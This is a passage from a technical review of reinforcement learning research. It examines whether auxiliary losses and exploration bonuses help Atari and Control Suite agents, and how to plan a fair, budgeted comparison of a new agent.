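| RAD | None | 666 | 5.3 |
| DrQ | None | 690 | 6.0 |

Cropping alone added 353 points to SAC's score, and CURL's contrastive loss added another 11. The standard error of that second gain is roughly 35 points, based on the paper's standard deviations, so the loss may have had no effect. Eleven of the 19 losses failed to improve on SAC-Aug(100). None of the 19 beat RAD or DrQ, and SimSiam and the image-order loss did worse than even SAC without augmentation.

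The auxiliary losses failed to beat RAD and DrQ, but this is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because those two agents use different augmentation. With the same crop as the other agents, DrQ scored 629, about level with DINO. DINO beat SAC-Aug(100) by 125 points, or about three and a half standard errors, whereas the best of 19 useless losses would typically lead by chance by about two. So at least one loss seems to help when the crop is held fixed. DrQ is still the better choice for these tasks, since changing the augmentation helped at least as much as the best loss and needed no extra objective.

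Of the eight losses that beat SAC-Aug(100), three predict the reward, including the second-best. Predicting the reward gives the encoder more direct information about the task than matching crops does.

### Searching for a better combination

A mixture of losses might work where a single one fails. Li and colleagues tested this with particle swarm optimisation, a search method in which many candidate settings move towards the best ones found so far. They used it to choose the weight of each loss and the size of the image before cropping.

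The first search, on the cheetah task alone, trained 50 candidates in each of 15 rounds with five seeds per candidate, or about 3,750 runs. The resulting agent, ELo-SAC, scored 354 on that task. SAC with no auxiliary loss also scored 354 when it cropped from 88 × 88 images instead of 100 × 100. The search had settled on images of 87 and 86 pixels, so cropping from smaller images may account for the whole gain over SAC-Aug(100) on this task.

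A second version reached 414 on the cheetah task but trailed RAD and DrQ overall. The third version searched all six tasks at once and averaged 669, just ahead of RAD's 666 and behind DrQ's 690. The size of the search favoured the mixture, and so did scoring it on the tasks used to tune it. On a harder reaching task outside the search, the mixture scored 98, against 262 for SAC-Aug(100) and 259 for DrQ.

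### Atari and a real robot

For Atari, Li and colleagues added the losses to DER, which they call Efficient Rainbow, and ran 20 seeds on each of seven Atari 100k games. Plain DER uses no augmentation. Unlike on the Control Suite, the versions with auxiliary losses used augmented images only for those losses and trained the Q-learning part on the original images. Two other agents trained the Q-learning part on augmented images. The average scores below are human-normalised and calculated from the per-game results.

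| Agent | Average score | Relative Score | Battle Zone | Frostbite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 0.38 | 2.1 | 14,840 | 873 |
| DER on augmented images | 0.36 | −2.2 | 4,770 | 1,470 |
| DrQ, modified | 0.37 | −0.3 | 7,600 | 944 |
| CURL | 0.34 | −0.5 | 5,100 | 928 |
| BYOL | 0.38 | 1.9 | 9,470 | 2,112 |
| DER with an autoencoder | 0.40 | 4.8 | 14,290 | 1,273 |

Li and colleagues conclude from the Relative Scores that augmentation hurt and only the autoencoder clearly helped. Both effects look doubtful in the human-normalised averages, where the autoencoder leads DER by 0.02 with a standard error of roughly 0.03. Relative Score exaggerates such gaps because it divides by the spread between agents, even when that spread is small. On James Bond, for example, all 13 agents scored between 282 and 321, while runs of DER alone had a standard deviation of 93.

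Augmentation changed scores on individual games much more than it changed the average. It cut DER's score on Battle Zone by two-thirds and raised it by about two-thirds on Frostbite. With only seven games, replacing one or two could reverse the overall conclusion. The modified DrQ is also a poor guide to the original because it uses CURL's Atari augmentation, which crops the image to 80 × 80, repeats the edge pixels to enlarge it and crops it again.

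In the last test, a real robot arm had to move its tip close to a cube, using images from two cameras. Li and colleagues trained with ten seeds for 100,000 steps. SAC learned nothing useful without augmentation, but with the crop from 100 × 100 images it beat CURL, ELo-SAC and DrQ. ELo-SAC kept the weights that the search had chosen for the simulated cheetah, so a different mixture of losses might have done better.

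### Did shared settings hold the losses back?

Li and colleagues gave every agent the same learning rate, although gradient size differs between losses. Their own experiments suggest that this choice mattered. On the cheetah task, scores tended to improve when they lowered the auxiliary loss's learning rate and kept the agent's the same. CURL's original settings for that task also used a learning rate five times lower than the shared one.

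The number of losses that failed in the main comparison, 11, partly reflects how carefully the losses were weighted. The clearest evidence is one of the 11, Predict-FR, which predicts both the next image's description and the reward. The description has many numbers and the reward only one, so averaging the error over all of them gives the reward almost no weight. When Li and colleagues weighted the two parts equally, the score on the cheetah task rose from 12 to 216. Over five of the six tasks (all but ball-in-cup), the reweighted version averaged 637, against 507 for SAC-Aug(100) and 645 for DrQ.

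This defense doesn't work for CURL, because on the Control Suite its designers themselves chose the shared batch size of 512 and gave the contrastive loss and the agent's own loss equal weight. But on Atari, they cut the contrastive weight to 0.05 on four of the 26 games. Cagatan and Akgun suggest that CURL does poorly on Atari because its batches of 32 contain too few non-matching images, and warn that larger batches could harm the reinforcement learning.

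The auxiliary losses also had the advantage of extra training. On the Control Suite, Li and colleagues updated the encoder twice per batch when they used an auxiliary loss, once for the agent and once for the loss, but only once for the baseline. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a survey, accordingly treats auxiliary losses as one way to use a larger training budget. Giving the baseline a second ordinary update on each batch would test whether a loss such as DINO helps because of its content or because of the extra training.

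In the main experiments, the agent and encoder are trained together, but an auxiliary loss might work better in a separate stage. In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues first trained the encoder on 100,000 steps of data from another agent, then trained the new agent for 100,000 steps. With an autoencoder loss, this raised the six-task average from 497 to 672. But SAC-Aug(100) averaged 776 when trained for 200,000 steps without pretraining, which uses the same total amount of data. CURL averaged 690 after 200,000 steps, so its loss seems to have hurt performance in longer training.

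### A loss that needs augmentation

In *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control*, Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion about contrastive losses in a harder setting, where unrelated videos play behind the simulated robot. They added two simple objectives to SAC: predicting the reward, and predicting the encoder's output for the next image from its output for the current one. Replacing the second objective with a contrastive version made the agent worse.

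Removing reward prediction hurt performance the most. Without it, the encoder tended to give every image the same description, which makes the next description trivial to predict but gives the agent no information. This is consistent with the good results of the reward-based losses on Li and colleagues' tasks, although those tasks have plain backgrounds.

Tomar and colleagues also suggest that cropping helps because the robot is always in the middle of the picture, so a crop removes only distracting background. When they moved the robot off-centre, RAD's normalised score with crops fell from 0.34 to 0.30. Zooming out so that cropping left more background in view lowered it to 0.23. They call the drop drastic, but the fall to 0.30 is well within the error margins of 0.14 and 0.08. Their explanation also can't account for results on plain backgrounds, where Laskin and colleagues found that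 hiding the border had little effect.

Tomar and colleagues' most informative result for Atari concerns SPR, which adds image augmentation and a future-prediction loss to DER. They tested each addition separately on 25 games, with five runs per game.

| | Original images | Augmented images |
|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary loss | DER | Collapsed, the worst of all agents tested |
| SPR's loss | About equal to DER | SPR, the best overall |

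In the 100-run comparison by Agarwal and colleagues, neither image augmentation nor SPR's loss helped DER by itself, but adding both nearly doubled its interquartile mean. If these results are right, the loss is useful on Atari because it lets DER benefit from augmentation. Testing the loss only on unaugmented agents would wrongly suggest that it is useless. Li and colleagues did not include SPR's multi-step loss among their 19 losses.

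The collapse is the least certain entry in the table. Tomar and colleagues used DrQ's augmentations and attribute the collapse to DER's distributional component, since DrQ does well with a different Q-learning agent. But when Li and colleagues trained DER with CURL's cropping augmentation, it scored only slightly lower on average. The collapse may therefore depend on the particular augmentation or the code.

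### Evidence from newer agents

Recent work supports augmentation more consistently than it supports any one auxiliary loss. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents to operate a diffractometer, an instrument used to study crystals by how they scatter radiation. It compared SAC and a newer agent, DrM, with and without random shifts, using the same encoder and five seeds. The shifts clearly helped both agents. This confirms the benefit of augmentation outside the standard benchmarks, but the experiment did not test an auxiliary loss.

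The best kind of augmentation depends on the task. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024), a benchmark of sliding-tile puzzles, replaced RAD's crops with greyscale conversion and shuffled colour channels on the basis of preliminary experiments. Giving every agent the same augmentation can therefore favour one method, just as sharing hyperparameters can.

Researchers who still use auxiliary losses now tune them more carefully. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) accepts that adding a self-supervised loss does not reliably beat well-tuned augmentation and can destabilise learning, and attributes this partly to the difficulty of coordinating that loss with the rest of training. *Enhancing Tactile-based Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (2025), a study of robots with touch sensors, tuned the auxiliary loss's learning rate and weight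 along with PPO's settings. It also gave the loss a separate, larger memory, because sudden changes in PPO's training data caused spikes in the auxiliary loss. Li and colleagues' joint framework had no such memory.

The evidence for self-supervised losses is stronger in world models, where the agent also uses the encoder's representations to predict the future. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) builds a world model with such losses, and an analysis of one Pong episode found that representations were harder to predict without an objective that keeps consecutive representations consistent. TWISTER, whose score fell sharply without its contrastive objective, provides better-controlled evidence. But a loss that improves a world model's predictions may not help a model-free agent such as SAC or DER, which makes no such predictions.

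## Do exploration bonuses help once every method uses the same base agent?

Exploration bonuses help a great deal on one game, Montezuma's Revenge, and very little across the rest of Atari. They looked more useful in earlier papers because those papers often paired a new bonus with a stronger agent, longer training or both. When researchers added several bonuses to the same Rainbow agent, a bonus from 2016 did about as well as one from 2018, and on most games no bonus clearly beat taking occasional random actions. Most of this evidence comes from the full Atari schedule of 200 million frames, not from Atari 100k.

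### What a bonus adds to the reward

An agent that learns only from the game score has little to learn from until it stumbles on a reward. An exploration bonus gives it extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations:

training reward = game reward + β × bonus

Here β sets the weight of the bonus. Researchers still judge the agent by its game score alone.

The simplest bonus is 1/√N for a situation the agent has visited N times. This fails on raw images because the same screen rarely appears twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They trained a density model, which assigns a probability to each image. If ρ is the probability of the current image and ρ′ is its probability after the model trains on that image once more, then

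pseudo-count N̂ = ρ × (1 − ρ′) ÷ (ρ′ − ρ)

bonus = 1/√N̂

If the probability rises from 0.0400 to 0.0495, the pseudo-count is 4 and the bonus is 0.5. If it rises only to 0.0401, the model had little left to learn from the image, so the pseudo-count is about 384 and the bonus is 0.05. Bellemare and colleagues used a simple density model called CTS. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) replaced it with a neural network, PixelCNN.

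Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, instead rewarded the agent for situations it could not predict. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels could watch leaves move in the wind forever. They therefore trained a network to work out which action the agent had taken from the images before and after it. This produces a description φ of each image that has no reason to include things the agent can't influence. A second network predicts the description of the next image, φ̂(s′), and the bonus is its squared error:

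bonus = ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

The third kind is random network distillation (RND), which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. It uses a network f with fixed random weights and trains a second network f̂ to copy f's output on the images the agent sees:

bonus = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The error is small on familiar images and large on unfamiliar ones. A random event such as a coin toss can keep the bonus high when the agent has to predict what happens next, but it doesn't here, because f always gives the same output for the same image.

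### How Montezuma's Revenge became the showcase

To leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, fetch a key and go back to open a door. Rewards are hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player, and the 2015 DQN scored 0. The first level has 24 rooms, so researchers can measure exploration directly by counting the rooms an agent reaches. After 50 million frames, Bellemare and colleagues' agent reached 15 rooms with its exploration bonus and two without it. With the bonus, it averaged 3,439 points after 100 million frames, more than any earlier published agent. Bellemare and colleagues also classed six other games as hard to explore and having rare rewards: Freeway, Gravitar, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture.

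Later papers reported higher scores on Montezuma's Revenge, but they also changed the training. RND scored 8,152 points using PPO after 1.97 billion frames, almost 20 times as many as the pseudo-count agent trained on to score 3,439. Scores also depended on whether training treated each lost life as the end of an episode. When Bellemare and colleagues added pseudo-counts to A3C, which learns from many copies of the game at once, it averaged 143 points with that setting and 1,127 without it.

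### One Rainbow for every bonus

Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, removed these differences by adding each bonus to Dopamine's Rainbow. They trained every agent for 200 million frames with sticky actions, kept Rainbow's own hyperparameters fixed and averaged five runs. As baselines without a bonus, they tested Rainbow with random actions, taken 1% of the time after an initial period, and Rainbow with noisy networks. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) extended the study to 60 games in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*.

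The researchers tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, trying 8 settings for CTS pseudo-counts, 25 for PixelCNN, and 54 each for curiosity and RND. They did not tune the two comparison methods. The table shows scores after 200 million frames. The win counts are calculated from the paper's per-game scores.

| Exploration method | Score on Montezuma's Revenge | Games won against random actions | Games lost |
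|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 780 | – | – |
| Pseudo-counts (CTS) | 5,028 | 18 | 41 |
| Pseudo-counts (PixelCNN) | 4,652 | 24 | 33 |
| Curiosity | 2,796 | 22 | 36 |
| RND | 5,199 | 25 | 34 |
| Noisy networks | 2,435 | 44 | 16 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, pseudo-counts and RND scored about six times as much as random actions. The oldest bonus, CTS, scored about the same as the newest, RND. Over all 60 games, every bonus lost more often than it won. If a bonus had no effect, a split as uneven as RND's would occur about 30% of the time, so RND may make no difference overall. A split as uneven as CTS's would occur less than 1% of the time, so CTS probably does harm. Noisy networks did much better across the 60 games, although they scored less than half as much as RND on Montezuma's Revenge.

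In the 2019 study, the bonuses performed about as well as random actions on five of six hard exploration games. On Gravitar, random actions clearly led in the extended results, with 1,999 points against 1,246 to 1,442 for the bonuses. "About as well" is only a rough description for the noisiest games, though. On Private Eye, curiosity led after 50 million frames with 12,156 points to 128 for random actions, PixelCNN led after 100 million, and curiosity and random actions were almost tied at about 26,000 after 200 million. Five runs are too few to rule out a real benefit on such a noisy game.

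Exploration bonuses sometimes hurt scores a lot on games where exploration is easy. On Up N Down, the best bonus scored 24,751, compared with 38,976 for random actions. On Chopper Command, RND scored 2,675 and random actions scored 12,578. But on Seaquest, CTS scored 27,028, higher than the 16,045 for random actions.

### How much of the progress came from the agent

Ali Taïga and colleagues infer that recent gains on Montezuma's Revenge may owe more to changes in the agent than to better exploration. Results for the CTS bonus on both DQN and Rainbow allow a fairly direct check. After 50 million frames, the two agents scored about the same, with 2,461 points for DQN and 2,550 for Rainbow. After 100 million, DQN had 3,439 and Rainbow had 5,119, so the stronger agent raised the score by about half with the same type of bonus.

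The other hard games support the inference more strongly. The next table combines Ostrovski and colleagues' scores for DQN with the Rainbow scores.

| Game | DQN | DQN with PixelCNN bonus | Rainbow | Rainbow with PixelCNN bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 30.8 | 31.7 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| Gravitar | 473 | 859 | 1,999 | 1,338 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 2,514 | 780 | 4,652 |
| Pitfall! | −286 | 0 | −5 | −11 |
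| Private Eye | 147 | 15,807 | 26,039 | 12,211 |
| Solaris | 3,483 | 5,502 | 1,793 | 1,252 |
| Venture | 163 | 1,356 | 1,592 | 1,537 |

Rainbow without a bonus outscored DQN with one on four of the seven games, including Private Eye and Venture, where the bonus had seemed to turn failure into success. Rainbow did so even though the scoring favoured DQN with the bonus, for which Ostrovski and colleagues reported the highest score during training.

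The first two columns overstate what the bonus did for DQN. The plain DQN scores come from an earlier paper, while the agent with the bonus also had a mixed Monte Carlo update, which moves each value estimate partly towards the full return the agent went on to receive. Ostrovski and colleagues found that on the hardest games, neither the bonus nor the update helped much alone, but together they produced rapid progress. Their explanation is that the bonus soon fades, so the agent has to learn from it quickly. Rainbow may already learn quickly enough. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that its prioritised replay can make a bonus redundant, because the agent can replay a rare event many times without visiting it again.

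Montezuma's Revenge doesn't fit this explanation. Rainbow scored 780 there without a bonus and about 5,000 with one, so the stronger agent can't replace the bonus. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that better agents explain much of the progress on the other hard games and some of the apparent progress from older bonuses to newer ones.

### Was the test fair to the bonuses?

Ali Taïga and colleagues used only RND's bonus, without the other techniques that Burda and colleagues had combined with it. Burda and colleagues estimated the value of the game reward and the bonus separately, and let the bonus return continue past "game over". In their ablations, the continuing return helped the agent find more rooms but left the average score about the same. Raising the discount factor γ for the game reward from 0.99 to 0.999 helped much more. Rainbow used 0.99, at which a reward 300 steps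 away keeps 5% of its value, compared with 74% at 0.999.

A longer horizon could help an agent with any bonus, and perhaps Rainbow without one, so leaving it out is reasonable in a test of the bonus itself. As a result, though, the study didn't measure how well the full RND method works.

Training length is a better objection, since Burda and colleagues trained for almost ten times as many frames. When Ali Taïga and colleagues extended some of their runs to a billion frames, only RND improved on Montezuma's Revenge, and no method clearly gained on the other hard games. But they had chosen their settings for 200 million frames, and they acknowledge that tuning for the longer schedule would probably improve the results.

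Burda and colleagues also ran PPO without a bonus for the same 1.97 billion frames, which makes a good controlled comparison.

| Game | PPO | PPO with RND |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 |

RND clearly helped PPO on three of the six games. Rainbow, exploring with random actions and no bonus, did well on two of them, Private Eye and Venture, in a tenth of the frames. So whether a bonus helps depends on the agent that uses it, and a result from Rainbow doesn't show that bonuses are useless for PPO.

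Exploration researchers commonly tuned their methods on a single game, Montezuma's Revenge. This favours a bonus on that game and may set β too high for games with frequent rewards. To check this, Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned CTS and RND on Pong, Asterix, Seaquest, Q*bert and Breakout. The best β for CTS fell to a fifth of its previous value, while RND's stayed the same. Scores rose on the five tuning games, but neither bonus did better on other easy games. Tuning on Montezuma's Revenge therefore doesn't explain most of the disappointing results.

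The fixed Rainbow settings may have held the bonuses back, since Hessel and colleagues chose them for an agent without a bonus. Five runs are also few for Montezuma's Revenge. Burda and colleagues got very different results when they repeated a five-run experiment with ten new seeds, and they suggest that much depends on single choices, such as whether the agent goes left or right from the first room.

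### Controlled comparisons since then

In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) tested PPO with and without RND on 61 Atari games, using the same bonus weight on every game. RND helped greatly on Montezuma's Revenge and hurt substantially on James Bond. With Rainbow as the base agent, all four bonuses had beaten random actions on James Bond, so whether a bonus hurts on a given game also seems to depend on the agent.

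Chen and colleagues explain the harm this way: the agent maximises the sum of game reward and bonus, and the best behaviour for the sum may not be the best for the game. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) cites a 1999 theorem that extra reward is guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged only if it has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is some score for each situation. The two bonuses in the 2026 study do not have this form.

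Chen and colleagues avoided choosing one β in advance by training two policies side by side, one on the game reward alone and one on the game reward plus the bonus. When the second policy earns less game reward than the first, their method gives the game reward more weight. The method matched the better of PPO and RND on both Montezuma's Revenge and James Bond, and they report consistent gains across the 61 games. This makes a bonus more practical, because few researchers have the resources to tune β for every game.

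Researchers who use the same base agent can still implement the same bonus differently. *RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) implements eight bonuses in one library and compares their scores with published ones. On 200 Procgen mazes, the published average rewards were 3.0 for E3B, a bonus for novelty within the current episode, 2.5 for curiosity and 1.7 for RND. In the library, curiosity scored 5.9, RND 5.0 and E3B 4.1, so E3B fell from first to last of the three. Yuan and colleagues attribute such differences to details like how researchers normalise rewards and images.

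Researchers have since extended comparisons on a common agent to robot tasks learned from images. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) builds its method and most of its image-based baselines on DrQ-v2, a successor to DrQ, for the MetaWorld robot-arm tasks. It warns that on-screen changes unrelated to the task can dominate a novelty bonus. Researchers also still use Montezuma's Revenge to showcase new methods. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced a new pseudo-count method and highlighted its results on that game and eight continuous-control problems.

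## How can a fair comparison be run on a limited budget?

Testing one new idea properly on Atari 100k takes about 4,500 GPU-hours, more than half of them for tuning. About 1,400 GPU-hours can support a narrower but still useful claim. With either budget, researchers should write down the claim before training anything, because it determines which agents they need to run.

Foresight, a hypothetical agent, extends DER with a loss that trains the network to predict its own representation of the next screen. Its designers also made two updates per interaction instead of one, randomly shifted the training images and used canonical Rainbow's larger network. In their first tests, Foresight's interquartile mean (IQM) was 0.31, compared with 0.18 for DER.

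### Stating the claim

"Foresight beats DER" compares two recipes that differ in at least four ways. The designers care about the prediction loss, so they should make the narrower claim that it raises an agent's IQM on the 26 games of Atari 100k when the updates, augmentation, network and tuning budget are held fixed. They should also decide the smallest gain in IQM that would matter, say 0.04, because this determines how many runs they need.

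Patterson and colleagues recommend the same narrowing in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*. For example, a researcher with a new way of sampling from a replay buffer can add it to two existing agents and compare each with its own original. Comparing the first agent with the new sampling against the second with the old would reveal little about the sampling, because the agents differ in many other ways. Fewer comparisons also need fewer runs. If Foresight's designers test it against four controls and correct for the four chances of a false alarm, each confidence interval becomes about 27% wider than it would be with one control.

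### The ladder of controls

The table lists the controls in order, with invented scores. Each one tests a different explanation for Foresight's lead.

| Agent | What changes from the row above | Explanation it tests | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER as published | – | The designers' copy of DER is faulty | 0.18 |
| DER with two updates | Twice as many updates | Extra training | 0.20 |
| Matched DER | Foresight's augmentation and network, with a separate search for settings | Augmentation, network and tuning | 0.27 |
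| Foresight without its loss | Foresight's own code and settings, with the loss switched off | Any other change in the code or settings | 0.26 |
| Foresight | The prediction loss | – | 0.31 |

DER as published is a check on the software. If it scores well below the known results, the other comparisons can't be trusted either.

For DER with two updates, the designers must count every gradient step. Auxiliary losses often get their own step, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues, so Foresight may train its image layers more often than its stated replay ratio indicates. Extra updates can also lower the score of an agent without augmentation, and augmentation can fail without a suitable loss, as it did for DER in one study. Testing each change alone would miss these interactions, so Matched DER includes all the changes except the loss.

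Matched DER and Foresight without its loss are nearly the same agent, but they are tuned differently. Foresight's settings were chosen with the loss on, so switching it off may leave the learning rate too high or too low and exaggerate the loss's benefit. Matched DER corrects for this by using the best settings from its own search. In the table, Foresight leads by 0.05 without this correction and by 0.04 with it, so the loss accounts for about a third of the original lead over DER. If Foresight had beaten only the version with its loss switched off, the gain would probably have come from tuning.

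### Tuning on games that don't count

The designers try 20 random settings each for Matched DER and Foresight, with three runs per setting on five games, and choose the best setting for each agent to use on all games. Both searches use the same ranges for the hyperparameters the agents share, and Foresight's search also varies the weight of the loss. If the best value lies at the end of a range, the designers should extend that range for both agents.

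The five games should not be among the 26 that the paper reports. Castro notes that this separation was once standard on Atari but has become less common. The usual full set has 57 games, so 31 are available. The designers should first run both agents on each candidate game, because they can't tell good settings from bad ones on a game where neither agent learns anything in two hours of play.

Patterson and colleagues show why the baseline needs its own search. On Lunar Lander, a simple task of landing a spacecraft, a new agent seemed much better than DQN with default settings from another task. After they retuned DQN for Lunar Lander, it improved greatly and the new agent's advantage disappeared. Foresight's designers will also have tried many settings during development, and they should count those trials in its tuning budget.

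The final runs use new seeds, which removes the bias from picking the best of 20 noisy scores. But Patterson and colleagues point out that a narrow interval from the final runs applies only to the chosen setting. With few tuning runs, the search may have missed a better setting. They suggest resampling the tuning runs with replacement many times and picking the best setting each time. If one setting scores best in most resamples, the choice is fairly secure. They also use the best scores from the resamples to estimate the method's best performance, but these scores tend to be too high because each is the highest of several noisy averages. New runs are safer for the reported result.

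### What it costs

At four GPU-hours per run, the two searches and the final test cost

20 settings × 5 games × 3 runs × 2 agents × 4 hours = 2,400 hours

26 games × 10 runs × 2 agents × 4 hours = 2,080 hours

The 4,480 hours come to about 187 days on one graphics card or 23 days on eight. The four-hour figure is an assumption, the midpoint of the three to five hours that Agarwal and colleagues needed, and an agent with twice the updates will take longer. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) gives a cloud price of about $2.60 an hour for one type of graphics card, or $0.78 if the provider may interrupt the work. At those prices the plan costs about $11,700, or $3,500 with interruptions allowed.

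This covers only Foresight and Matched DER. The other controls add to the bill:

| Control | Extra GPU-hours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| DER as published | 60 | Three runs on five games, checked against released scores |
| DER with two updates | 1,040 | Final runs only, or 2,240 with its own search |
| Foresight without its loss | 1,040 | Final runs only, because it reuses Foresight's settings |

The full ladder therefore costs 6,620 hours. Most groups will have to cut something, and the next table puts the least harmful cuts first.

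| Cut | Hours saved | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Run each setting once per game, then give only the best five two more runs | 1,200 | Small, though bad luck may eliminate a good setting |
| Drop DER with two updates | 1,040 | No estimate of how much the extra updates contribute |
| Search 10 settings instead of 20 | 1,200 | The chance of trying one of the best 10% of settings falls from 88% to 65% |
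| Do 5 final runs per game instead of 10 | 1,040 | The smallest gain the test can reliably detect rises from about 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Drop Foresight without its loss | 1,040 | An unnoticed difference in code could explain the gain |
| Test on 10 games instead of 26 | 1,280 | The claim covers only those 10 games |

The first cut is the safest because changing the settings usually affects the score more than repeating a run does. Omi and colleagues suggest 25 to 50 settings as a practical budget. With only the first two cuts, the plan takes 4,380 hours. That is slightly less than the original two-agent plan, and it includes Foresight with its loss switched off.

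The detectable gains in the table are rough estimates that assume scores vary as much, relative to their size, as in the *MHWA* experiments. With that much variation, the margin on the difference between two agents that score around 0.3 would be about 0.03 with ten runs on each of 26 games, 0.04 with five runs and 0.05 with three. Three runs are also risky because their intervals tend to be too narrow.

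A group with one graphics card and two months has 1,440 hours. That is enough to try 10 settings for both Foresight and Matched DER with one run per game (400 hours) and then do five final runs on all 26 games (1,040 hours). The group could confirm a gain of 0.06 but would probably miss one of 0.03. It couldn't tell how much of Foresight's lead over DER comes from each of the other changes.

### Testing on fewer games

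Aitchison and colleagues looked for small sets of games whose scores predict an agent's median score on the full 57-game Atari benchmark. Using published scores for 62 algorithms, they fitted a linear formula for each possible set of five games, predicting the median from the logarithms of the five scores. They kept the set with the smallest error on algorithms left out of the fit.

| Set of games | Typical error in the predicted median |
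|---|---|
| Name This Game only | 27% |
| Atari-3: Battle Zone, Name This Game, Phoenix | 14% |
| Atari-5: Atari-3 plus Double Dunk and Q*bert | 10% |
| Atari-10: Atari-5 plus Amidar, Bowling, Frostbite, Kung Fu Master and River Raid | 7% |
| The seven games of the 2013 DQN paper | 39% |

A single well-chosen game predicted the median score better than the seven games used for DQN. Aitchison and colleagues also provide three separate games for tuning, Assault, Ms. Pac-Man and Yars' Revenge. To test Atari-5 on new data, they applied it to a later paper that compared four agents. It underestimated the medians by 19% on average, but the errors were mostly in the same direction, so scores relative to the best agent were off by only 7%. Two agents, C51 and IQN, swapped places in the ranking.

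Atari-5 is useful for a first look, but its error of 7% to 10% is as large as many claimed improvements. It also predicts hard exploration games poorly, so it is a bad choice for testing exploration bonuses. It doesn't suit Atari 100k well either, because three of its games (Double Dunk, Name This Game and Phoenix) are not among the 26 in that benchmark, and its formula predicts the median over 57 games.

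Hand-picked sets are riskier. Castro compared DQN and Rainbow on several subsets of Atari games, with five runs per game, and found that the ranking could change dramatically with the subset. Omi and colleagues measured how often this happens in continuous control by drawing 2,000 random subsets of each size from their 57 datasets. Under both of their summary scores, the top algorithm differed from the one on the full set for about 25% of subsets of 10 datasets and 15% of subsets of 20. For each of three algorithms, they could find a subset on which it came first. Researchers who use fewer games should therefore choose them by a stated rule before seeing any results.

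### Borrowing code and runs

Shared software reduces the work needed to run the controls. Dopamine includes DER and other Atari agents, and CleanRL keeps each algorithm in a single file, which makes changes easy to see. *rliable*, the library that Agarwal and colleagues released, computes the IQM, its confidence intervals and performance profiles.

Agarwal and colleagues also released the score of every run in their study, including 100 runs per game for DER, so DER as published takes only 60 hours in the plan. This time saving depends on matching their conditions, such as 10-step returns, 100 test episodes after training and the same rule for lost lives.

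Run-level scores let others reanalyse a study without training anything. Averages don't, since an interval or a test needs the individual runs.

### Tests, intervals and stopping early

After the runs, the designers must judge whether the difference is real. A significance test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two agents were equally good. Agarwal and colleagues advise against such tests because readers often take "not significant" to mean "no difference", and because a trivial difference becomes significant with enough runs. Patterson and colleagues add that a p-value of 0.05 doesn't mean a 5% chance of error, and cite simulations in which as many as 26% of such findings could be false. Both groups prefer a confidence interval for the difference, which also shows how large the gain might be. For a single planned comparison, the two methods usually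 lead to the same conclusion, because a 95% interval that excludes zero generally corresponds to a significant result at the 5% level.

Tests are more useful for deciding when to stop. If researchers check the results after each of five equal batches of runs and stop at the first p-value below 0.05, they will find a "difference" between two identical agents about 14% of the time. Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023), in *AdaStop*, propose a test that allows for these repeated checks:

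1. Train each agent N times and calculate the difference between their average scores.
2. Shuffle the scores between the two agents at random, many times, and calculate the difference each time.
3. Stop if the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones. The threshold is strict enough to keep the total false-alarm rate over all the checks at 5%.
4. Otherwise train each agent N more times and repeat, up to K batches.

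With batches of five, the first ten scores can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, ignoring which group is which. With at most six checks, the first check may use up only a sixth of the 5%, or about one of those splits. The test can therefore stop after the first batch only if every run of one agent beats every run of the other.

Mathieu and colleagues tested AdaStop on published scores for two algorithms that control a simulated running robot. With batches of four runs and at most five checks, it detected the difference 82% of the time and used 12 runs per agent on average. Standard tests with a fixed number of runs needed 15 per agent to detect it 80% of the time. The saving is modest, and it disappears when the agents are about equally good, because AdaStop then uses its whole budget. They offer a shortcut that also stops early for ties, but they have not proved its guarantees.

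The 5% false-alarm rate is guaranteed only when the agents have the same distribution of scores. In a simulation where two agents had the same average but one did well in only 10% of its runs, the test found a difference up to 20% of the time. Deep reinforcement learning agents sometimes behave like this, so Mathieu and colleagues recommend setting the maximum number of runs per agent to at least 30.

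AdaStop also handles only one task at a time, and Mathieu and colleagues call the correct way to combine Atari games an open problem. Foresight's designers could treat one run on each of the 26 games as a single "super-run" and apply the test to the super-runs' average scores. But 30 super-runs of two agents would take 6,240 hours, three times as many as the fixed test, and the designers would need to reserve that much time in case of a tie.

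### What to report

A reader should be able to check the comparison without writing to the designers. For Foresight, the paper should give:

- the range of every setting in the search, the number of settings and runs for each agent, the tuning games, and the trials from development;
- the raw score of every run on every game, including failed runs;
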